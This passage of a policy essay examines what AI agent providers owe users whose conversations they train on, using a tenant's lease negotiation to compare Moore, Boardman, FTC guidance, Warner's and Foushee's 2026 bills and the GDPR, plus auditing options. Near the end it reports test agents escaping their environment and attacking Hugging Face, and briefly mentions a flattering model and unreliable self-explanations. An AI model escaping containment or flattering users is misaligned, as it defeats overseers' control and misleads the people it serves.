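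The court rejected Moore's other main claim, that he still owned the cells and so had a right to the money made from them. It reasoned that he had never expected to keep the cells, and that the patented cell line was legally distinct from what the surgeons removed. The majority also feared that, if he had a property right, scientists would be punished for using the cells without knowing that anything was wrong. It noted too that the proteins the researchers hoped to manufacture were the same in every human being. A provider could similarly argue that a lesson like "list three comparable flats" is no more Ana's than anyone else's.

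Golde argued that research on tissue he had already removed could not affect the patient. Panelli agreed, but only for a doctor who had no research plans when he recommended the procedure. If a doctor already had such plans, they might influence him, even unconsciously.

Ana's provider always has such plans. They matter most when they change what the agent does, such as when it tries a new opening on her landlord or asks about her salary when that isn't needed for the letter. That question would be like Moore's extra blood samples. If the agent would have written the same letter anyway and the provider only trains on it later, the *Moore* rule less clearly applies. Panelli also accepted that a research interest might play so small a part in a recommendation that the doctor need not mention it. The case for asking Ana about routine training therefore rests more on *Boardman* than on *Moore*.

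Justice Mosk, dissenting, called the new right to disclosure "largely a paper tiger". To win, Moore would have to prove that no reasonable person in his position would have agreed to the operation if Golde had told the truth, and hardly any jury would believe that of a man with leukaemia. Disclosure also let patients refuse but gave them no right to share the profits. And the duty applied only to Golde, because the university and the companies were not Moore's doctors.

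Ana would have the same difficulty, because she would probably have accepted help with her lease even if she had known about the training. A provider that owed only the *Moore* duty could therefore break it and lose almost nothing. Under the profit rule in *Boardman*, she wouldn't have to prove that she would have refused.

### Explaining the arrangement at the start

A provider's first duty is to explain how the agent learns before the user relies on it. Lange counts candour among the things developers owe their users. It also has a practical purpose, because many users don't know what happens to their data. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven students raised concerns before the study began about not knowing where their data went, how long companies kept it, or whether companies trained on it or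 sold it. About half of the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) wanted to know who could see their conversations. One also wanted an independent check that companies deleted what they promised to delete.

Privacy policies don't answer these questions well. King and colleagues found that developers often wrote that they "may" use chats for training, and concluded that a company that writes this does use them unless it explicitly denies it. According to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), no provider's policy covered everything the researchers looked for, and some providers seem to have borrowed clauses from one another. One passage about thumbs-up ratings in the policy for Grok, xAI's assistant, closely follows an earlier one from Anthropic, with "Grok" in place of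 "Claude". Borrowed wording may still be accurate, but it suggests that lawyers included the clause to protect the company rather than to describe its own practices to users.

### Announcing changes

The provider's second duty is to tell users when the arrangement changes. The US Federal Trade Commission enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. In a 2024 blog post, FTC staff warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to loosen its data practices, for example to train AI on data it already holds, and tell consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

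The staff's main precedent was a twenty-year-old case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme. The company had promised to keep customers' information private, but then rented it to marketers and changed its policy to allow sharing, without telling customers or getting their consent. The post also cited a recent case against a genetic testing company, which the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) identifies as 1Health.io.

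The staff also wrote that a business cannot unilaterally go back on its commitments after collecting the data. Loeb & Loeb interpret this position as requiring affirmative consent for material retroactive changes. If Ana's provider promised in March not to train on her negotiation, an email in June announcing the change would be enough notice for her future conversations, which she can take to another provider. For the March negotiation, the provider would need her agreement, however prominently it announced the change.

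This protection works only if the company has promised something definite. A provider whose policy has always said it "may use data to improve our services" can go from fixing bugs to training a negotiating model without changing the policy, so it never has a change to announce. Vague terms at the start therefore weaken the second duty as well as the first. Providers should announce changes in what they do, including new uses for old data, even when the policy already covers them.

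### Flagging a particular choice

The third duty, the closest to *Moore*, is for the provider to tell Ana beforehand when the wish to learn has influenced what the agent will do for her. Erickson proposes that an agent disclose a conflict, perhaps in a line at the top of the message, whenever a reasonable person would think its owners' financial or political interests had compromised it. He has in mind cases like loan advice on a platform funded by payday lenders, but the test works for experiments too. In the trial on 100 tenants, a reasonable tenant would want to know that the engineers expected the new opening to do worse.

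She would not want to know about every test of a button's colour. Aguirre and colleagues point out that companies required to declare conflicts of interest tend either to bury the declarations in terms nobody reads or to show so many that people dismiss them, as they do Europe's privacy notices. A provider could choose to flag an experimental choice only when it looks much worse than the usual one or when the task is serious.

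The model usually can't tell that it is the version being tested, so the provider's software has to attach the flag. Telling Ana needn't spoil the experiment, because the result depends on her landlord, who doesn't know which letter he is getting.

### "Do you learn from this conversation?"

Many users will never read a notice but will ask the assistant whether it learns from their conversations. Ana probably wanted to know whether the provider may train the next version on what she said. If it may, "No, I don't learn from our conversations" could mislead her, even though in most systems it is true in the narrow sense that the model's weights stay fixed while it is replying. "Yes, I learn from everything you tell me" could also mislead her, by making her think the agent will remember her $1,900 limit next year even though its memory is off.

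A good answer would separate memory, training, human review and experiments, and would reflect Ana's own settings. For example, the agent could tell her that training is off for her account, that it will keep a note about the lease unless she deletes it, and that the company may still train on the whole conversation if she clicks thumbs up. The model can't work this out by itself, because its training text about the provider's practices may be out of date and it can't see her settings unless the provider's software supplies them. If it lacks the information, it should tell her so and show her where to look. A confident false answer would be worse than no answer, as it was when Moore asked about his cells.

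There seems to be no published test of whether assistants accurately describe their own learning from users. The closest is *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025), in which researchers asked four chatbots about their training. All four replied that their training data had been filtered to reduce bias. DeepSeek V3 added that its developers had avoided sensitive and personal information "without proper authorization". Users cannot tell from such a reply whether it is true or only the kind of thing chatbots have learned to say.

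A test of whether an assistant describes its data use accurately wouldn't be hard to design. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asks models to state their safety policies for 45 kinds of harmful request, in terms concrete enough to check against their behaviour. An auditor could similarly ask an assistant whether it learns from the conversation, using one account with training on, another with training off and a third belonging to a business. If the assistant said no each time, it would be wrong about at least the first account.

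### Warnings that backfire

Accurate disclosure can still leave people worse off. The classic evidence comes from experiments by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, described in Cain's *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. In the first, 147 students estimated the value of six jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value. Advisers helped them, and could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30.

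Estimators received advice on the value of jars, which were worth $18.16 on average. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate. The rest earned more when the estimates were too high, and half of these conflicts of interest were disclosed in large bold type under the advice.

| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
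| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made advisers inflate their advice by another $4.00, but the gap between the advice and the estimates grew by only about $2.50. Estimators who got a warning were almost exactly right on average, but their guesses were more scattered and so typically further from the true value. The increase in error was statistically significant, but the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold.

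In the first experiment, nearly everyone undervalued the coins, so inflated advice sometimes pushed people towards the truth. The second experiment, with 261 people, therefore used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who disclosed it suggested $255,394. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

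Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. The evidence is better for the second explanation. In a follow-up study, people judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. In a different follow-up, on exaggeration, many of the advisers who changed their advice made it more biased, but a smaller group became more restrained.

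People receiving advice also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, and gave them suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down, but these warnings made no significant difference.

A warning can even make bad advice harder to refuse. In another set of experiments, advisers recommended one of two dice games to a "chooser". One game was worth more than twice as much, but some advisers gained only if the chooser picked the other. Among choosers advised to pick the worse game, 52% did so when they didn't know about the conflict and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made choosers trust the advice less but feel more pressure to take it, partly because refusing would have looked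 like an accusation. Choosers resisted better if they decided in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict secretly from someone else.

Other researchers have found in experiments that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, when clients could punish them, or when professional norms required them to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made dishonest advice unrealistically easy to recognise, whereas most biased doctors sincerely believe what they recommend. Cain is defending his own work, but the reply fits personal agents well. Ana's letter might fail because it was experimental or because her landlord was stubborn, and she would never know which. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, find that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse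 even when advisers care about their reputations, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition would help Ana less, since she can't see what a rival's letter would have achieved.

These experiments studied people advising other people, and a language model presumably feels no guilt that a warning could relieve. Its engineers do feel guilt, and they may try riskier letters once users have been notified. Training could also produce the exaggeration without anyone intending it. If users hesitate over letters marked as experimental, and the provider rewards the agent whenever a user approves one, the agent will learn to recommend the marked letters more forcefully.

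A warning about learning is also harder to use than a warning about a sales commission. Someone making an estimate who knows that their adviser wants a high number can at least guess lower, but Ana wouldn't know whether an experimental letter was likely to be too firm or too soft. The warning helps her only if it comes with an alternative. The provider should show her the experimental letter and the usual one outside the chat, select the usual one by default, and keep the agent from arguing for either.

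### A notice for Ana

A provider that followed these rules could show Ana something like this when she first asks for help with her lease:

> Your agent keeps notes on your lease so that it can help you again, and you can read or delete them at any time. Our staff will not read this negotiation unless you agree or our software finds signs of danger. When the negotiation is over, we will ask whether we may train our shared model on it, which would help other tenants but probably not you. Saying no will not change your service. If you say yes, we cannot remove what the model learns. We do not use what we learn from tenants to help landlords bargain against them. If we want to test a new approach on your lease, we will first show you our usual one and let you choose. We will ask you again before we put anything you have told us to a new use.

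The disclosure takes about half a minute to read. Its first sentence covers only memory, because people easily confuse notes kept for their benefit with training that benefits other people. The sentence about staff answers the question many chatbot users had, and it includes the exception for danger because the promise would be false without it.

The request to train comes after the negotiation, when Ana will know what she has revealed. The request includes the words "probably not you" because so little of the benefit goes to her. She also needs to know that she loses nothing by refusing and that agreeing is permanent, since either fact could change her answer.

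The offer of the usual approach lets her decline an experiment that worries her. The last sentence commits the provider to asking again even if its lawyers think the old wording covers the new use.

The sentence about landlords will be the hardest for a provider to write truthfully. A provider that pooled what it learned from all its users would instead have to tell Ana that her negotiation may help landlords get more rent from tenants like her. Few companies would want to publish that, and some might change their practices to avoid it, which might protect Ana more than reading the disclosure would. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public disclosures about health and safety help, it is usually because the organisations making them change their behaviour.

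## Who should set the limits and check that they are kept?

A provider could give Ana a perfect notice and then break every promise in it without her knowing, because she can't see what it does with her negotiation afterward. Someone else has to set rules that the provider can't change, and someone has to check whether it follows them.

The available rules are easiest to compare when applied to a single practice. Suppose the provider records every action its agents propose and whether the user approved, edited or rejected it. Each night it turns these responses into rewards and updates the model that all its users share. That night's update would include Ana's approval of the $1,840 counteroffer. Cursor already does something similar for programmers, with more frequent updates.

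Two American bills and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would each treat this practice differently. The bills are Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* and Representative Valerie Foushee's *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026).

| | AI AGENT Act | People-First Chatbot Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the provider train nightly without asking? | Probably not | No | Sometimes, if it tells people and lets them object |
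| Would Ana's consent make it lawful? | Apparently not | Yes | Yes, if she gives it freely |
| Who could act against a breach? | The FTC | The FTC, the states and anyone injured | Data protection authorities and the people affected |
| Status | Introduced in the Senate on 21 July 2026 | Introduced in the House on 9 July 2026 | In force |

### Is improving the model part of the service?

Warner published a discussion draft of his bill in June 2026 and introduced it in July as S. 5051. The Senate's record lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. Like Foushee's bill, it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

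The bill would let people use an agent of their choice on any platform with more than 50 million American customers, and would impose duties on those agents in return. It would not cover an agent that only drafted letters for Ana to send herself, but it would probably cover one that sent them through a large email service.

Under the June draft, an agent may use a person's data only as "reasonably necessary" to provide the services she has delegated to it. It may not sell the data or use them for advertising, behavioural profiling or "any other secondary commercial purpose". The draft does not mention training a model, so the nightly update is lawful only if improving the model counts as part of the service.

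A provider could make a decent case that it does. Websites change and landlords try new tactics, so an agent that stopped learning would soon serve its users badly. The draft also requires agents to act with the care and skill of a prudent person. The provider could add that advertising, profiling and sale all exploit users, whereas a better model helps them. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like the items before it.

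At best, this gets the provider past the ban on secondary purposes. The provider still has to show that the training was necessary for what Ana delegated, which was one negotiation. Her letter had already been sent when the training began, and she would have received the same service without that night's update. So the better reading is that improving a shared model is not part of the delegated service, although keeping notes for her own agent is. Warner's staff seem to read the limit narrowly too, since *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes it as restricting commercial use of data "beyond what's strictly necessary".

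The bill as introduced may leave providers more room. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as barring "unrelated secondary commercial purposes". Improving an agent is closely related to running one, so a provider would argue that the ban doesn't cover it. The June draft gives the FTC a year to write regulations, which could settle the question in a sentence, but the question is important enough that Congress should settle it itself.

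If nightly training breaches the duty, Ana can't permit it. Under the June draft, neither a contract nor "any form of user consent" can waive an agent's duties, and Davis Wright Tremaine describe the duties in the introduced bill as non-waivable too. This is stricter than *Boardman* and the Stanford proposal, which both allow informed consent. A provider might ask Ana to delegate a further service, such as "help improve the agent", and argue that training is necessary for it, but a regulator would probably treat this as a waiver.

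The draft is much looser about commissions. An agent may not act in a way that benefits the agent "to the detriment of the user", so a gain that doesn't harm her is allowed. Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* accepts that providers might earn money from affiliate links, as long as the agent doesn't subordinate the user's interests to its own. This seems backwards, because a commission can distort the advice Ana gets, while routine training happens after she gets it. The clause also needs redrafting to forbid benefits to the provider, because an agent is software and has nothing to gain.

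When setting a fine, the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation, and the maximum for breaking an FTC rule is more than $50,000 per violation. A provider that trained on a million people's data for one night could in theory be fined $50 billion. No court would impose that much, but even a tiny fraction of it would be a strong deterrent. A user could complain to the FTC, but the June draft gives her no right to sue.

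### Asking first, and not punishing refusal

Foushee's bill, H.R. 9619, grew out of a model law that Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The Consumer Federation of America (2026) lists seven states where legislators introduced versions of the model law in the first half of 2026: Arizona, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, South Carolina and Vermont. EPIC reports that New Jersey is also advancing one. These state bills could matter more than the federal one, which would leave in place any state law that protects users at least as well.

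Under H.R. 9619, a provider would need affirmative consent before training on an adult user's chats or personal data. It could not train at all on data from users it knows, or should know, are under 18. The consent request would have to stand alone and be easy to understand, and refusing would have to be as prominent as agreeing and take no more steps. Neither continued use nor acceptance of general terms would count as consent. Because the definition covers consent to "an act or practice", the provider could presumably ask Ana just once for consent to nightly training.

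The definition of training may not cover every kind of user feedback. Training means using "input data" to adjust a model, and input data means information that a user provides to the chatbot. The emails Ana pastes in plainly qualify. Her click on "approve" probably does too, but a provider could argue that she gave it to the surrounding app and not to the chatbot. If that argument succeeded, the provider could train without consent on which of its own letters people accepted, and nightly training consists mostly of this. Naming ratings, edits and approvals in the definition would rule out that argument.

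The bill also forbids worse service or higher prices for people who refuse. A provider therefore couldn't reserve its best model for users who contribute data. It probably couldn't give contributors a discount either, since everyone else would then be paying a higher price. This protects people who would otherwise share their private affairs to save money, but it removes one of the simplest ways of paying users for valuable data. A provider might still be able to pay separately for a particular set of conversations if it charged everyone the same price for the service.

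Under the bill, testing for risks of harm to users doesn't count as training, and neither does changing a model to address those risks. A provider could therefore correct an agent that was encouraging delusions without first asking the people affected. But the exemption uses the word "harm" rather than the bill's narrower term "covered harm", which means death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency that needs urgent treatment. Paying $40 a month too much is a harm in the ordinary sense, so a provider could describe most improvements to its rent letters as safety work, and somebody would have to check whether they were.

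Foushee's bill is about data that change a model, so it may not cover an A/B test in which the provider tries two openings on tenants and keeps the better one. Warner's bill would cover that test if the new opening risked foreseeable harm or departed from what users reasonably expect. Warner's bill would also stop the provider from using Ana's negotiation to help landlords, whereas Foushee's would allow it if Ana agreed to a broad enough request.

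Anyone injured by a breach of the privacy rules in H.R. 9619 could sue for actual damages or up to $10,000 per violation, whichever was greater. If the provider broke the rules knowingly, a court could award up to five times that amount. A user with no measurable loss might still struggle to show that she was injured.

### Legitimate interests in Europe

Under the GDPR, a company that trains on personal data without consent usually relies on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis, as Google does. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, explained how this basis applies to AI models. The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Using the data must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way to achieve it. The interests and rights of the people whose data is used must not outweigh the company's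 interest, which depends partly on what those people would reasonably expect.

Improving an agent is a legitimate interest, so nightly training easily meets the first condition. Necessity is harder to show, because the provider might learn nearly as much from approvals without the letters, or from paid volunteers. The balance between the provider's interests and the user's depends on the task. A user who has seen a clear notice may well expect the provider to train on her corrections to a recipe, but she would hardly expect it to train on the reasons she can't leave her flat. Nightly training could therefore be lawful for recipes, if users have an easy way to object, but doubtful for leases. For health data, a legitimate interest is not enough by itself, and the provider would usually need explicit consent.

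The GDPR also protects Ana's landlord, whose emails the agent reads and who has never seen the provider's notice. American proposals focus on the user, and European law is clearly better in this respect.

Fast training weakens the right to object. If Ana objects on Tuesday, the provider must normally stop using her data, but the model was already updated with it on Monday. The Board has said that authorities can order a company to erase unlawfully used data and, in some cases, the model itself. That power is a serious threat to a company that ignored the law altogether, but authorities are unlikely to use it over one late objection.

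Courts have been fairly generous to developers so far. In May 2025 a German appeal court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and accepted that the company had a legitimate interest. The court ruled in urgent proceedings and considered only material people had chosen to publish, so the ruling offers little support for training on private negotiations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed stating in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI. They would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights, and people would have an unconditional right to object.

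The provider is the first to decide whether its own interest in Ana's data outweighs hers, which is a problem for loyalty. An authority may review that decision years later. The trustee in *Keech* could also have told himself that taking the lease was reasonable.

### Why testing the agent is not enough

Testing the agent is the cheapest check. Test sets such as Loyal Agent Evals are meant to show whether an agent puts its user first. A tester might ask an agent to book a hotel when the best one for the user pays no commission but a worse one does, and see which the agent picks.

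Ellen Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that people want several things at once, such as a low price and an ethical seller, and an agent often has to infer how much each matters. This makes disloyalty hard to detect, because a bad choice of hotel looks the same whether the agent misjudged the user or favoured its provider.

No test of behaviour can show what the provider does with the record afterwards. Suppose two providers run identical agents. One deletes the record of Ana's negotiation at midnight and the other trains on it. Both agents send her the same letter, so they get the same score. Their models will also be almost the same the next day, because one conversation among millions hardly changes the weights, and training with differential privacy would ensure this.

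Auditors can get round this to some extent by planting evidence. Suppose an auditor opens 1,000 accounts, turns training off in all of them and gives each agent a different invented sentence. If the provider trains on the accounts anyway, and the model memorises each sentence with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one turns up is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%.

If the probability is only 0.1%, the chance falls to 63%. Finding a planted sentence would be strong evidence of a broken promise, but finding none would prove little, because models memorise few of the passages they see once. The method also fails if a model is trained only on approvals, which may contain no sentence to memorise.

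Someone therefore has to inspect the provider's own records. The June draft of Warner's bill requires agents to log the actions they take on a user's behalf and show her the log on request, but that log wouldn't cover what the provider does with her data. Ana would see that her agent emailed the landlord at 10:14, but not that the provider trained on the email that night.

Goodman doubts that anyone can yet audit agents as the bill envisages, because models' explanations of their actions are unreliable, and when many agents interact it can be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. That is a good reason to be cautious about auditing loyalty in general. Auditing the use of data should be much easier, since an auditor could check whether Ana's letter was in Tuesday's batch by looking at files, without having to judge motives. The auditor would need a list of the records in each update,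 the users' consent settings at the time, the code that calculates the reward, and a list of the products that use the resulting model.

Outsiders can reconstruct much of what AI agents did if the logs survive. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Davis Wright Tremaine report that METR, an independent evaluator, later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. Counting how many users' conversations entered a training run is a smaller task than that investigation.

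European law requires much less. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and the official template includes a question about whether they used people's interactions with the model. Ana can find out from the answer that the provider learns from its users, but not whether it respected her settings.

### Who appoints the checkers?

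Four kinds of checker could look at these records or at the plans behind them. They differ mostly in whom they answer to.

| Checker | Appointed by | Can see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review board | Usually the organisation it reviews | Plans for learning, including the reward and the tasks affected | A learning activity before it starts |
| Outside auditors | The provider or a regulator | Training records, if the law or a contract gives access | Nothing directly, though a regulator can act on their findings |
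| Data trust or elected representatives | Users | Proposed uses and reports on results | Access to members' data |
| Separate user-welfare team | The provider's managers | Almost everything | Whatever the managers allow |

American medical review boards must have at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. These rules don't guarantee a careful review. In 2009 congressional investigators invented a study of a surgical gel and sent it to three commercial boards. Two rejected it and the third approved it. A company that can choose its board can look for a lenient one, so a regulator should assign boards to agent providers.

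Technology companies have tended to let such boards give advice but not veto decisions. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board that advised against a trial of Taser-armed drones. In 2022 the company announced that it would develop them anyway. It paused the project after an outcry, and nine board members resigned. The board had some influence in the end, but only because its members were willing to resign publicly.

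Medicine's data monitoring committees are better suited than review boards to overseeing training that never stops. Their members are independent of the researchers and see a trial's results while these are still hidden from patients and doctors. In 2002 one such committee recommended ending an American trial of combined hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women about three years early, because the harms, including breast cancer, outweighed the benefits. The researchers stopped the treatment. A similar committee could receive results from nightly training, broken down by type of user, and suspend the training if tenants who can't move started doing worse.

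The main problem with auditors is who pays them. A settlement with the FTC required Facebook to hire an outside firm to assess its privacy controls every two years. The firm, PwC, concluded that the controls were working effectively between early 2015 and early 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained millions of users' data through a quiz app. Warner's office cites the same app as a reason to register agents.

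There is good experimental evidence that auditors report more truthfully when someone other than the audited company chooses, pays and checks them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories cut pollution. Auditors who check training records face the same temptation to report what the company wants if it chooses and pays them.

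Warner's bill falls short of that standard. The FTC could recognise independent bodies to certify agents, and the provider of a certified agent would be presumed to comply. A certifier could not belong to a provider or get most of its revenue from a single one. A certifier paid equally by three providers would therefore qualify, even though refusing to certify one could cost it a third of its income. Pooling the fees and assigning certifiers at random would fix this cheaply.

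Regulators can make a company delete or retrain its models, which auditors can't do. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos, and the RealPage settlement requires the company to retrain models that break the settlement's rules. But regulators answer to others too, and Goodman notes that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. She thinks the bill may assume that regulators are more independent than they are, especially where it requires every agent to register with the FTC before working on large platforms.

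Users could appoint their own checkers. In a data trust, trustees control members' data and owe their duties to the members, so they could license the data for some purposes and refuse others. Tenants who pooled their data this way would have bargaining power that none of them has alone. Genomics England, which holds patients' genetic data, includes patients on the committee that decides which researchers may use the data, though this doesn't show that involving patients improves its decisions.

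Direct votes have a discouraging record. Facebook used to let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of them took part. In the last vote, in 2012, about 88% of voters opposed the changes, but only around 670,000 people voted and the rule required some 300 million. Facebook adopted the changes, which included abolishing the votes. A small elected panel would be more realistic. Tenants and landlords would need separate representation, since a single trust for both would have the same conflict of interest as the provider.

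The remaining option is to separate the people responsible for growth from those responsible for users' welfare, as Lange suggests. A welfare team knows the product better than any outsider and can object before a release. But the company can overrule the team, as OpenAI did when a team rightly complained of flattery in HH.

Banks have tried a firmer version. In 2003 ten large American banks paid about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their analysts had praised companies to win investment banking business. They also had to separate analysts from investment bankers and stop the bankers from influencing analysts' pay. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009) that recommendations became less optimistic but also less informative. Separation probably works only if the welfare team's pay doesn't depend on growth and the team can delay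 a release without its managers' permission.

Auditors whom the provider pays for but doesn't choose seem the most useful of these checks, because all the others rely on information that somebody has to verify. But auditors can only check whether a rule is being followed. A panel of users is better placed to decide whether a lesson learned from tenants should ever reach a landlord's agent.

### What strict limits would cost

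One objection is that limits on training protect the companies that already have the data. A large provider has learned from billions of conversations, and a ban would leave its model intact while preventing a new competitor from catching up. The GDPR had a similar effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after enforcement began. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, partly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising.

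Complicated rules add to large companies' advantage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and describes the resulting requirements as increasingly fragmented. A large company can afford lawyers in every state, and it can also help write the laws. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

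Lawmakers can reduce this problem without giving up the limits. They can apply the limits to data companies already hold, so that a large provider can't keep retraining on old conversations that a newcomer could never collect. Warner's bill would also force large platforms to admit competitors' agents on fair terms, which would help a small company more than a licence to train on its few users. Newcomers can also pay for data, and they may need far less of it if methods like the one Asghari and colleagues tested work with real people.

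Another objection is that limits slow down safety improvements. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and a flaw seriously harms one user in every 100,000 tasks. That is 100 people a day, so if a review delays the correction by a week, 700 more people are seriously harmed. Foushee's exemption for harm would avoid the delay. The June draft of Warner's bill has no such exemption, so a provider would have to rely on the weak argument that protecting other users was necessary for the service Ana delegated.

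Safety work should be exempt from the limits but audited. A provider could correct a dangerous flaw immediately, as long as it recorded which conversations it used and kept them out of ordinary training. It should never need permission to return to an earlier version, which is how OpenAI dealt with its flattering model. An auditor could then check whether the safety updates had also made the agent better at selling subscriptions.

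The objection that strict limits would make agents worse for everyone is partly true. Suppose only 30% of users agree to share, and an agent's failures fall with the tenth root of the amount of data it learns from. Losing 70% of the data would then multiply failures by

1 / 0.3^0.1 ≈ 1.13,

so an agent that failed at 10 tasks in 100 would fail at about 11. The exponent is only a guess, but returns to data usually do diminish. The loss would be larger for people with unusual needs, for whom the provider has few examples to begin with, unless it recruited and paid more of them to take part.

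A ban that consent can't lift is harder to defend. It makes sense for acts that no informed user would want, such as using her negotiation to help her landlord, because a provider that asks often enough will eventually get a careless yes. But Ana might be glad to share a settled negotiation to improve other tenants' letters, and the June draft would apparently stop her. Congress could keep the ban on waiving loyalty while the agent is acting for her, and use Foushee's standard of consent for training afterwards. A provider that wanted the lease data would then have to ask 10,000 tenants fairly for consent and accept their answers, which would take longer than collecting all the data overnight.
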